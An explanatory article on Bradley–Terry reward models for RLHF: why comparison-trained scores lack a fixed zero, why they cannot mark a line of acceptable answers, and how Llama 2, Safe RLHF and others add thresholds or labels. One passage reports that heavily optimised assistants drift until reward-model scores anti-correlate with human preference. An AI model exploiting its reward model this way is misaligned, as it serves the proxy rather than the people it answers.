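# Shift invariance and sigmoid saturation in Bradley–Terry reward models

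## How does a Bradley–Terry reward model turn comparisons into scores?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements when nobody can write a formula for what the system should do. For example, programmers have no test for whether an answer is helpful, but most people can pick the better of two answers. Developers collect thousands of these choices and use them to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the score. They then train the assistant to write answers with high scores.

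The Bradley–Terry model is the standard way to turn choices into scores. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 for ranking things that people compare in pairs. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry reward models as the most common kind of reward model.

Suppose a reward model has to score three answers to a parent who asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish three-year-old. Answer G is good. It gives the right dose for the child's weight and says how long to wait before the next one. Answer M is mildly flawed because the dose is right, but the parent has to find it in three paragraphs about fevers in general. Answer C is catastrophic because it gives ten times the right dose. The answers differ in quality, but they differ far more in severity, meaning the harm each would do if the parent followed it. C could kill the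 child, whereas M would only waste a minute of the parent's time.

### From labels to a trained assistant

Lambert breaks RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then gather human preferences and fit the reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

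Some early successes were outside language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair. From 900 comparisons gathered in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, which are hard to write a reward for by hand.

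*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the idea to text. Labellers picked the best of four responses, so that each reading of a prompt was used to judge several responses. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used pairs. Labellers read a Reddit post and two summaries, then chose the better summary. The reward model began as a copy of a summarising language model, with a new output layer that returns a single number.

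For the last step, the team did not train on the raw score alone. The reward for an answer was

R = r(answer) − β · log[π(answer) / π₀(answer)]

where r is the score, π is the probability that the assistant currently gives to the answer, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of its starting model gives to the same answer. The second term is the KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie), and β sets its weight. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become three times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.1 × log 3, or about 0.11 points.

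*Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two reasons for the penalty. It stops the assistant from producing only one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. The paper also varies the penalty to test the effect of heavier optimisation. As optimisation increased, labellers at first liked the summaries more, then less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

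In the second step, developers fit the score to predict which of two answers a labeller will pick. In the third, they treat it as an amount, averaging it over many answers and trading it off against the KL penalty. Whether the score is suitable for this depends on how the fitting works.

### One pair, worked by hand

Bradley and Terry gave every item a positive number, its worth, and supposed that A beats B with probability worth(A) / (worth(A) + worth(B)). Now write each worth as e^r, where the score r may be any number, positive or negative, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the worth of A. The result is the form that reward models use:

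P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The gap Δ is the difference r(A) − r(B). Equal scores give a gap of 0 and a probability of one half. Solving the formula for Δ gives log(P/(1 − P)), the log-odds that a labeller prefers A. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other.

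Suppose a half-trained reward model gives G a score of 2.0 and M a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, e^(−1.5) is 0.223, and σ(1.5) = 1/1.223 = 0.818. The forecast is that a labeller will prefer G about 82 times in 100. Once a real label arrives, the Bradley–Terry loss measures how badly the forecast did:

Loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the labeller picks G, the loss is −log 0.818 = 0.20. If the labeller picks M, the gap changes sign and the loss is −log 0.182 = 1.70. (Some papers write the same loss as log(1 + e^(−Δ)), which also gives 0.20 for the first label.) Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs. A label for G therefore pushes the two scores slightly further apart, while a label for M pulls them together more strongly.

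If 82 of 100 labellers prefer G and 18 prefer M, the average loss on this pair is lowest where σ(Δ) = 0.82, which gives a gap of about 1.52. This gap is the 82-to-18 split converted to log-odds. The labellers chose between G and M but didn't rate how much better one was.

### A hidden quality and a noisy judge

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out the same model for chess in the late 1920s, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it independently (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). Bradley came to the model through work on food. His *Paired Comparisons* (1982) presents the method as a way to run experiments where there is "no natural measuring scale", as with taste, smell or colour, and where a taster judging many samples at once soon tires.

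Scores fitted to pooled comparisons don't show whether the judges agreed. In one of the 1952 examples, two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three diets, and each judge compared every pair of diets five times. The pooled results give the second diet a worth of 0.427 and the first a worth of 0.248, so the second should win about 63% of tastings between them, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.54. But when the model is fitted to each judge's choices separately, the second diet's chance of beating the first is 90% for one judge and 36% for the other. Two judges who both slightly preferred the second diet could have produced the same pooled gap.

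The usual justification for the formula assumes that a judge perceives each item's true quality, which nobody observes directly, plus a random error, and picks whichever item seems better at that moment. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed this model in 1927 with normally distributed errors, which lead to a curve slightly different from the sigmoid. Errors from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that arises as the largest of many random values, lead exactly to Bradley–Terry. A wins when r(A) + error(A) exceeds r(B) + error(B), which means that error(B) − error(A) is smaller than the gap Δ = r(A) − r(B). The difference between two independent Gumbel errors of the same scale follows the logistic distribution, and the probability that a standard logistic variable falls below Δ is σ(Δ). In practice the two curves usually give very similar fits, according to Hamilton and colleagues,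 so it makes little difference whether the errors are really Gumbel.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out this picture's assumptions about people who label chatbot answers. Each answer has one fixed quality, but each labeller perceives it through a personal bias and always picks the answer that looks better to them. The randomness comes from drawing a different labeller each time. On a companion web page, Sun, Shen and Ton add the intuition that a label is close to a random guess when two answers are nearly equal in quality.

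The unit of a Bradley–Terry score is the scale of the labellers' noise. The formula has no separate constant for the size of their errors, because the scores can absorb it. A gap of 3 therefore means a difference in perceived quality three times the scale of that noise, whatever that difference amounts to in usefulness or harm. Real noise is considerable. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. If every pair had the same gap and the researchers judged independently, that rate would imply a gap of about 1.65, or an 84% chance that any one of them picks the better summary. Pairs vary, so 1.65 is only a rough guide to the size of the gaps.

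The noise model also underestimates errors on very easy pairs, because people sometimes click the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted preference at 95% no matter how large the gap in scores. The standard reward-model loss for language models doesn't include this correction.

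In a typical reward-model dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, which is far too few to estimate a separate score for it. The pork example had thirty tastings among three diets, enough to give each diet plenty of comparisons. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two language models, has far more. Sun and colleagues cite over 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. A reward model can still score an answer with few comparisons because its network computes the score from the text, so a label on one pair also changes the scores of similar answers to other prompts. The score of C thus depends on how labellers treated other answers across the dataset, and C can receive a score even if no labeller ever saw it.

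*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls a reward model a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device", and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute utility. It recommends testing the model on comparisons outside the training data and checking the calibration of its probabilities and the behaviour it leads to.

### Why developers ask for comparisons

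Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons rather than absolute scores mainly because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons. They also tested the learning side separately, with a program that supplied the true reward in place of a human. On the simulated robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning to predict the reward totals, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better. The team had clipped the Atari rewards, which left little more than their sign, and noted that the robot tasks needed the relative sizes.

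The case for comparisons is good but not overwhelming, and they did not entirely replace ratings. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* trained on comparisons, but had labellers rate summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality to find out in which respects they had improved.

In many datasets, the labeller compares two answers and also records a preference strength, which rates how much better the winner is. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for A, through a tie, to a strong preference for B, and an eight-point scale from early RLHF work that has no option for a tie. Most developers discard the strength before training and keep only the winner and the loser.

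### The parent's three answers

In the paracetamol example, careful labellers will prefer G to M, G to C and M to C. On a strength scale, they might mark the first preference "slightly better" and the other two "much better". Once a developer drops the strengths, "G over M" and "G over C" become the same kind of record.

Suppose training ends with scores of 2.0 for G, 0.5 for M and −1.5 for C. These scores put the three answers in the right order, which is enough to pick the best one, but a developer may want to use the scores for more than ranking.

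The parent should never receive C, even if every other available answer is worse. That requires an acceptability line, a score below which an answer is forbidden whatever the alternatives. The loss doesn't determine where that line belongs, because it depends only on the gaps between scores, and adding 10 to all three would leave it unchanged. Zero is therefore an arbitrary place for the line, even though M scores above it and C below.

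The gaps between the scores also look odd. M, the rambling answer, scores 1.5 below G, the crisp one, and C, the tenfold overdose, scores 2.0 below M. The second gap is only slightly larger than the first, even though an overdose is much worse than rambling. More labels may widen it, but the sigmoid flattens once a pair is clearly ordered, and a label that records only which answer was preferred contains no information about harm.

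## Does anything in the training fix where zero lies?

The comparisons don't, and the proof takes one line. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x, and add some number c(x) to the score of every answer to that prompt. For any two answers A and B, the new gap is

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The added number cancels, so every predicted probability and every loss value stays the same too. This property is shift invariance.

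The shift also leaves the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each score, unchanged. For one comparison with gap Δ, the gradient is −σ(−Δ) for the preferred answer and +σ(−Δ) for the rejected one. A training step taken directly on the scores therefore raises the preferred answer's score by as much as it lowers the rejected answer's, so their average does not change.

Suppose that training on further labels has spread the scores of the parent's three answers to 2 for G (the correct dose), −1 for M (the correct dose buried in three paragraphs) and −6 for C (the tenfold overdose). Adding 100 to each score gives 102, 99 and 94.

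| Comparison | Gap before the shift | Gap after the shift | Predicted preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G over M | 2 − (−1) = 3 | 102 − 99 = 3 | 95.3% | 0.049 |
| M over C | −1 − (−6) = 5 | 99 − 94 = 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 |
| G over C | 2 − (−6) = 8 | 102 − 94 = 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 |

Both sets of scores fit the labels equally well, although the overdose scores well below zero in one set and 94 in the other.

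### A different shift for every prompt

The number c(x) can differ from prompt to prompt, because labellers compare answers to the same prompt and c(x) cancels within each comparison.

Suppose another user asks for a letter threatening a former partner, and labellers compare two answers that both comply. One letter is menacing but vague, while the other names the partner's workplace and a date. Most labellers prefer the vague letter, and the reward model scores the two at 4 and 1. Neither letter should reach the user, yet the vague one outscores G, the correct dose for a feverish child. If the developer subtracts 12 from both letters' scores, they become −8 and −11, and the vague letter falls below the tenfold overdose. The fit to the labels doesn't change, because the two scores still differ by 3.

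*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) contains the general form of this example, for a version of the model that also allows for home advantage. If the items fall into two groups and nobody has compared an item in one group with an item in the other, doubling the worth of every item in one group adds log 2 (about 0.69) to each of their scores but leaves the likelihood (the probability the model gives the observed choices) unchanged.

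### Counting the missing constants

Statisticians represent a set of comparisons as a graph, with a dot for each item and a line between any two items that have been compared. Ranking all the items requires a connected graph, in which a path of lines joins every pair of items. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), the model can determine scores only up to an additive constant, so statisticians add a constraint, usually by requiring the scores to sum to zero or setting one reference item's score to zero. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) confirms that one constraint is enough, because on a connected graph, adding the same number to every score is the only change that leaves the predicted probabilities of the observed comparisons the same.

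Many other constraints would also fix where zero lies. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) allows any weighted sum of the scores to be set to zero, provided that the weights don't add up to zero. Setting r(M) = 0 therefore works, but setting r(G) − r(M) = 0 doesn't, because shifting all the scores leaves the gap between them unchanged.

A unique best fit needs one more condition, which the same paper proves necessary and sufficient. When an arrow is drawn from A to B for every case where somebody preferred A to B, it must be possible to get from any item to any other by following the arrows. If every labeller prefers G to M and M to C, no arrow leads back to G, and the loss keeps falling as the gaps between the scores grow without limit.

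Consistent labels don't determine the additive constant either. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a test for whether scores can reproduce a set of preferences exactly: the log-odds must sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. The parent's answers pass, since the loop from G to M to C and back to G gives 3 + 5 − 8 = 0. But even when preferences pass, the scores that reproduce them are unique only up to an additive constant.

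In Chatbot Arena, language models are compared with one another on many prompts, so one constraint fixes zero for all their scores. Reward-model data are much less connected. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on 6,766 pairs of answers, one per prompt. If every answer had its own free score, no comparison would link one pair to another, and each pair would have its own undetermined constant, 6,766 in all.

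Comparisons between answers to different prompts could connect the separate groups of compared answers, and 6,765 well-chosen ones would reduce the missing constants to one. Sun and colleagues argue for such comparisons for a different reason. They show that, under fairly broad assumptions, answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average than answers to the same prompt, which makes the labels more reliable. Some of the judgements would be strange, such as whether a rambling answer about paracetamol is better than a polite refusal to write a threat. The comparisons would put every answer on one scale, but they wouldn't establish any point on it as the limit of what is acceptable.

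A zero set by convention does not mark the line between acceptable and unacceptable work. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, rank students' work from teachers' comparisons and require the scores to sum to zero. Zero is then the average score of the submitted work, even if every essay deserved to fail.

### Uses that tolerate the ambiguity

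An undetermined constant doesn't always matter. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a reward partially identifiable when several reward functions fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. They treat this ambiguity as harmless if all of those functions give the same result for whatever the developer wants to compute from the reward.

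Picking the best of ten answers to one prompt passes this test, because adding c(x) to all ten leaves the winner unchanged. Blocking every answer that scores below zero fails it. The scores 2, −1 and −6 would block M and C, whereas 102, 99 and 94 would block nothing, and both sets fit the data. (Training an assistant is more complicated, but it too mostly involves choosing among answers to the same prompt.)

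Skalse and colleagues also work out which comparisons would determine the missing constant. In their setting, an agent receives a reward at each step, and labellers choose between stretches of its behaviour with the noise that the Bradley–Terry formula describes. With unlimited data, the frequency of each choice gives the exact difference between the two stretches' total rewards. If labellers may compare stretches of any length, one of them can be empty. An empty stretch has a total reward of zero by definition, so comparing another stretch with it gives that stretch's total. Such data determine the reward of every step that can occur.

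If labellers see only complete runs from a starting state, one can adjust the reward of each step so that the adjustments cancel along the way and add the same number to the total of every run. Skalse and colleagues prove that one can't rule out such a change from these comparisons. In their setting, labellers may compare runs from different starting states, so the added number must be the same for every starting state. For a chatbot, the starting state is the prompt, and labellers compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own number.

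An empty answer can't serve as the zero point, because it is an answer like any other and its quality depends on the prompt. It is a poor reply to a parent with a feverish child but a good one to a user who wants a threatening letter.

### What sets the constant in practice

A trained reward model outputs definite numbers, so something has to set the constant. The candidates are the starting weights, any regularisation (a penalty that keeps scores or weights small), and the use of one network for all prompts.

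A very simple reward model might add one weight if the answer is correct, another if it is brief, and a third if the prompt is about medicine. G, M and C all answer a medical prompt. G is correct and brief, M is only correct, and we assume C is neither. The gap of 3 between G and M sets the weight for brevity at 3, and the gap of 5 between M and C sets the weight for correctness at 5. The medical weight appears in all three scores and cancels out of every gap, so its gradient is zero and it keeps the value it had before training. G, M and C score 2, −1 and −6 if that value was −6, and 102, 99 and 94 if it was 94.

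In a real network, if the output layer includes a constant term, the comparisons give that term no gradient, just like the medical weight. But the other weights help to score every answer, so a training step that widens the gap between two scores usually shifts the prompt's average score as a side effect.

Regularisation can fix where zero lies. If a developer adds a small penalty on the squares of the scores, then among all the shifts that preserve the gaps, the penalty is lowest where the scores for a prompt average zero. The parent's answers then score about 3.67, 0.67 and −4.33, which looks sensible because only the overdose is below zero. But if C had never been among the answers, G and M would score 1.5 and −1.5, and the harmless rambling answer would fall below zero. The two threatening letters, whose gap is also 3, would get the same two scores, so the vague threat would score the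 same as the correct dose.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses this kind of penalty for software agents. The method sorts an agent's attempts at a task into buckets by outcome, fits Bradley–Terry scores within each bucket, and re-centres them after every step of the fitting. This is reasonable because the next stage of the method uses only the relative values. Penalising the network's weights rather than its scores keeps the weights small, but does not set a particular constant for any given prompt.

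Weight sharing is the most helpful of the three. In the simple model, correctness adds 5 to the score on a tax prompt and on a medical one, because the same weight applies to both. A correct, brief answer scores 8 on every prompt, plus the contribution of the topic weights. If those weights are small, scores for different prompts are roughly comparable. Weight sharing can therefore make a reward model somewhat consistent across prompts, even though its training data contain no comparisons between them.

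The labels don't guarantee that consistency, since they would fit equally well if every medical answer scored 100 points more. Sun and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about smoothness, a network trained on enough comparisons recovers the true reward up to an additive constant. Their guarantee holds on average over the kinds of pairs in the data, so it doesn't cover gaps between prompts when the two answers in each pair share a prompt. Skalse and colleagues make the related point that, in situations very unlike the ones it was learnt from, a reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency towards some solutions over others.

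Sharing helps least when all the answers to a prompt have the same serious fault. Both letters threaten the former partner, so a weight for threats would cancel out of the difference between their scores, and that comparison can't train it. The vague letter still gets 3 points for brevity, and perhaps more for following the instruction well. Only comparisons in which just one answer contains a threat can train a weight against threats.

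### How few comparisons cross the line

Meta counted comparisons of this kind when it collected safety data for its Llama 2 chat models, released in 2023. Labellers wrote prompts, with instructions to concentrate on adversarial ones, and chose between two answers from the model. Meta also recorded whether each answer was safe, which divides the comparisons into three bins:

| The two answers | Share of safety comparisons |
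|---|---|
| Preferred answer safe, other answer unsafe | 18% |
| Both safe | 47% |
| Both unsafe | 35% |

Meta excluded any pair in which a labeller had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it assumed people would prefer the safer answer. In 82% of the comparisons, both answers were safe or both were unsafe.

The Bradley–Terry loss applies in the same way to all three bins. In the 35% of comparisons where both answers are unsafe, it pushes up one unsafe answer's score because the other answer was worse. These comparisons are almost twice as common as those between a safe answer and an unsafe one.

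The 18% are still valuable because they can train a weight against unsafe content, and the network may apply that weight to prompts where every available answer is unsafe. But they teach only the gap between safe and unsafe answers. A reward model could score the safe answers at 3 and the unsafe ones at −2, or at 13 and 8, and fit the 18% equally well. Labellers also often designed the prompts to provoke bad answers, so ordinary conversations, where most answers are harmless, would probably produce even fewer comparisons between a safe answer and an unsafe one. Meta's safety labels did record whether each answer was safe, but the Bradley–Terry loss takes only a winner and a loser as input, so it cannot use those labels.

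Wang and colleagues let their labellers choose among six preference strengths, from response 1 being much better to response 2 being much better, or select "Neither response is valid". The guidelines reserved this option for serious failures, where neither answer followed the instructions or was correct. In one example, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco, and the two answers are 8 p.m. and 10 p.m. The correct time is 4 or 5 a.m. the next day, depending on daylight saving time.

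A labeller who had to compare the two would be ranking one wrong time above another. The "neither" label is more informative because it records that both answers fail. It was also the only one of the seven options that let labellers judge the answers against a standard instead of against each other. Wang and colleagues excluded these labels from the data. They had little choice with the Bradley–Terry loss, which needs a winner in every comparison. The exclusion probably removed little data. Three to five people labelled each task, and fewer than 10% of tasks had under three usable labels, either for this reason or because labellers had skipped them.

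### Scores from −33.50 to 2.654

Wang and colleagues' best reward model was excellent at ranking. It scored 94.1% on RewardBench, a public test of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must score a better answer above a worse one, and led a table of more than 140 models on 1 October 2024.

The model's scores on the RewardBench answers ran from −33.50 to 2.654, so zero lay near the top of the range. Wang and colleagues first trained it by regression to predict labellers' ratings of single answers, on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful). They then trained it further with a Bradley–Terry loss that gives more weight to strong preferences. Finally, they exaggerated the change in its weights between those two stages by a factor of 1.52. That last step may account for some of the spread, but starting with a meaningful zero did not keep the final scores near the original scale.

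Wang and colleagues recommend regression models for filtering data by a fixed threshold, because these models' scores mostly stay between 0 and 4 and each value has a meaning. They write that Bradley–Terry models suit only relative filtering, such as keeping the best of ten answers to the same prompt.

They support this with the distribution of their best model's scores. An answer that scores −15 on RewardBench is equally likely to be the better or the worse one of its pair. This would be expected if each prompt had its own constant, but it doesn't prove that each does. Some RewardBench tasks pair a good answer with a great one, so the worse answer can be acceptable, and even a reward model with a meaningful zero would give some worse answers the same score as some better ones. The −15 result does rule out using the score alone to tell which answers people would choose.

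In the opposite direction, Wang and colleagues took a model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss and retrained it to predict the 0-to-4 ratings. It reached 92.2% on RewardBench, below the 93.0% of a regression model trained without that first stage. They attribute the lower score to the model's initial predictions, which ran from about −35 to 5, a much wider range than the ratings, and so produced very large errors at the start of retraining.

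Ratings can miss differences that comparisons pick up, which helps to explain why developers accept scores that lack a zero. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, Wang and colleagues' labellers still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

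## Can an acceptability line be added to the scores?

Developers can add an acceptability line, but its meaning depends on the information they use to place it. They can get information about answers from judgements of single answers or by letting labellers reject everything they are shown, but not by recentring the scores.

### Recentring the scores

OpenAI set a zero point by convention when it trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following assistant. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers had written answers, called demonstrations, to some of the prompts. Because the loss is shift-invariant, the team added a constant to the reward model's output before reinforcement learning so that the demonstrations scored zero on average.

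Zero then marks the average answer written by a careful person. Plenty of acceptable answers score below it, including many of the demonstrations. The constant is also the same for every prompt, so it can't correct a shift that differs between prompts. In the running example, the vague threatening letter scores 4, the correct dose 2 and the tenfold overdose −6, and subtracting any number from all three leaves the letter with the highest score.

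*Helping or Herding?* (2023) uses a convention that does act on each prompt. Its method trains several reward models and combines their scores, for instance by taking the median or the minimum. If one model scores G and M at 2 and −1 while another scores them at 102 and 99, the minimum always comes from the first model, so the second has no influence. To prevent this, the method adds a small penalty on the square of each pair's summed scores, which pulls the sum towards zero.

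This gives the models a common convention, which is enough for the method. But in a single pair, one answer still scores above zero and the other below, even when both are dangerous.

### One threshold for every prompt

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a calibration layer for uses such as safety gating, because a single Bradley–Terry score isn't a probability. In a simple version, the developer uses answers that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable to fit two numbers, a and b, so that σ(a·r + b) estimates the probability that an answer with score r is acceptable. The developer can then block answers for which this probability is too low.

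The labels supply a constant, b, but again only one for all prompts. Any threshold that blocks the letter, which scores 4, also blocks the correct dose, which scores 2. A single threshold therefore works only if the network scores responses to different prompts on roughly the same scale.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes two reward models that Meta used for its Llama 2 chat models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A sigmoid converts their scores to values between 0 and 1, and the team used a single threshold, treating safety values below 0.15 as unsafe. On the raw scale, the threshold is log(0.15/0.85), or about −1.73.

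On Meta's safety test set, the threshold had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55. This recall means that it catches 55 of every 100 unsafe answers and misses 45. The precision means that 89% of the answers it flags are unsafe, so for every 55 unsafe answers it catches, it also flags about 7 safe ones.

The precision depends on how common unsafe answers are. If the test set had the same mix as the rest of Meta's safety data, about 44% of its answers were unsafe. That is about 127 safe answers for every 100 unsafe ones, so 7 false alarms would be just over 5% of the safe answers. If only 1% of answers were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, the threshold would catch 55 of the 100 unsafe answers in a set of 10,000 and wrongly flag about 530 safe ones, a precision of about 9%. Ordinary safe answers are probably easier to recognise than safe answers to adversarial prompts, so the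 real precision should be higher.

Meta didn't use the threshold to block answers during reinforcement learning. It used it to choose between the two scores:

R_c = R_s if the prompt is tagged as risky or R_s < 0.15, and R_c = R_h otherwise

Here R_s is the safety score and R_h is the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. The team then reversed the sigmoid, whitened the results (usually this means rescaling them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), and subtracted the KL penalty.

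On tagged prompts the threshold changes nothing, because the safety score applies anyway. On other prompts, an answer above the line is judged on helpfulness alone. If nobody tagged the paracetamol question and the overdose answer had a safety score of 0.3, its danger would not affect its reward.

An answer below the line isn't forbidden either. With a safety score of 0.14, its reward before whitening is log(0.14/0.86), or −1.8. A harmless but useless answer to the same prompt, with a safety score of 0.9 and a helpfulness score of 0.05, gets −2.9, so training would favour the answer below the line.

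### Labels inside the loss

Safety labels can do more if they are used during training. Labeling both threatening letters unsafe can train the model to give threats a negative weight, which comparing the two letters can't do.

Meta's safety data included such labels, and Touvron and colleagues added an auxiliary loss that trains the safety model to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. They compared the results on the safety test set:

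| Measure | Without the auxiliary loss | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, safe answer preferred to unsafe | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, both answers safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Accuracy, both answers unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Unsafe answers with a raw score below zero | 73.0% | 90.4% |

The labels barely changed the ranking, but they cut the share of unsafe answers scoring above zero from 27% to under 10%. The comparison omits the share of safe answers scoring below zero, which matters because a model that scored everything below zero would catch every unsafe answer. Meta's choice of a 0.15 threshold, well below the 0.5 that corresponds to a raw score of zero, suggests it wanted fewer false alarms and accepted lower recall.

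*Safe RLHF* (2023) spells out how labels fix the zero. It trains one model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, in which higher scores are worse. Crowdworkers compare answers for harmlessness and also label each answer. An answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. For each pair, the cost model's loss is

Loss = −log σ(C(worse) − C(better)) − log σ(s(worse) · C(worse)) − log σ(s(better) · C(better))

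where C is the cost, and s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the boundary and has a cost of zero.

Suppose the cost model gives the specific letter a cost of 4 and the vague one a cost of 1. Both are harmful, so the two label terms add up to 0.33. Subtracting 5 from both costs gives −1 and −4, which leaves the comparison term unchanged but raises the sum of the label terms to 5.33. The loss is therefore no longer shift-invariant, and it pushes both costs above zero.

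The resulting line was fairly accurate. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds of the project put 85.8% of test answers on the correct side of zero, although it ranked only 70.4% of pairs correctly. But the team applied the line less strictly when training the assistant. They originally wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but this was hard to enforce, so they limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable safety allowance. Without that allowance, nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 would pass, because their average is −0.8.

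The assistant still became much safer over the three rounds, as the share of its answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The team also added new adversarial prompts during those rounds, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the labelled zero.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that comparisons can outweigh the labels. Five answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five labels. If all five answers are safe, the comparisons still raise the cost of the least safe one, and Pandit and colleagues argue that this can push its cost into the unsafe region.

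The objection depends on how often each label counts. Suppose all five costs start at zero. The least safe answer appears in four comparisons, and each contributes a gradient of size 0.5 that raises its cost, for a total of 2. If its label counts once, it contributes only 0.5 in the other direction, so the first training step moves the cost above zero, which is the wrong side. But the loss in *Safe RLHF* includes both labels with every pair, so this answer's label counts four times and the gradients cancel. With further training, all five costs end up below zero if the network can move the scores freely, because lowering them all by the same amount reduces the label terms and leaves the comparison terms unchanged. The conflict is more likely to persist when shared weights prevent the scores from moving freely.

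Real cost models make such mistakes, whatever the cause. In one example from Pandit and colleagues, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the answer is to call a locksmith or wait. The Safe RLHF cost model marked this harmless answer as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues attribute the error to the model's sensitivity to words such as "lock picking". They replace comparisons with safe and unsafe labels and train a classifier on those. The classifier agrees with human safety judgements about 92% of the time.

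### Good, normal and bad

A line between safe and unsafe gives only two levels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) divides a scale from 1 to 9 into three. Its reward model gives each answer a probability for every whole-number score on the scale, and the final score is the probability-weighted average. The predicted chance that answer A beats answer B is the chance that a score drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's.

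The scale has fixed ends, but comparisons alone don't establish which scores are acceptable, so the method also uses a label that sets the range for each answer's score: 1 to 3 for bad, 4 to 6 for normal and 7 to 9 for good. Both threatening letters would be labelled bad. Training could still put the vague one at 3 and the specific one at 1, but it would no longer favour scoring the vague letter above the correct dose.

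The levels had mixed effects on ranking. For the 32-billion-parameter version, accuracy on PPE Correctness, a test built from tasks with checkable answers, rose from 66.1% to 67.3%. On RewardBench it fell from 91.3% to 88.9%, and the average over four benchmarks fell from 74.2% to 73.9%. According to the paper, noisy labels are the suspected cause. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated each answer on several qualities, and the average rating determined the level. People then moved incorrect answers in areas such as mathematics and coding down to "bad". An answer like the overdose could follow instructions well but contain one fatal number, and averaging could still place it at too high a level.

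The levels did more to make the scores meaningful. On RewardBench they reduced the calibration error, the typical difference between the model's confidence and how often it is right, from 10.6% to 5.2%. In another test, experts picked 100 clearly good answers and 100 clearly bad ones. Without the levels, the model mostly scored the good answers above 5 and the bad ones below. Adding the levels moved the good answers' scores towards 7 to 9 and the bad ones' towards 1 to 3. This is encouraging, but the test left out borderline answers, where the position of a line matters most.

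The paper includes a harder test with 500 role-play questions, each with five to ten answers that human experts labelled. The levels raised the share of questions on which the top-scoring answer wasn't bad from 56.1% to 59.3%. The share for a Bradley–Terry model was 54.3%. With the levels, the top-scoring answer was still bad on about four questions in ten.

The extra information comes from the labels, and the numbers that separate the levels are a convention. When the team used a scale from 0 to 9 with unequal levels, the benchmark average changed by only 0.1 points.

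Developers can also train on absolute ratings alone. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared the two approaches on HelpSteer2 data, which has both ratings and comparisons for the same answers. Models that predicted the ratings beat Bradley–Terry models by a large margin, whereas earlier work with models of about 70 billion parameters had found little difference. So giving the scores a meaningful scale needn't reduce accuracy.

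In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train one network with two outputs on both comparisons and ratings. One output is a score learned from comparisons, and the other is a set of ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The loss still depends on the comparison score only through differences between responses, so that score's zero point remains undetermined.

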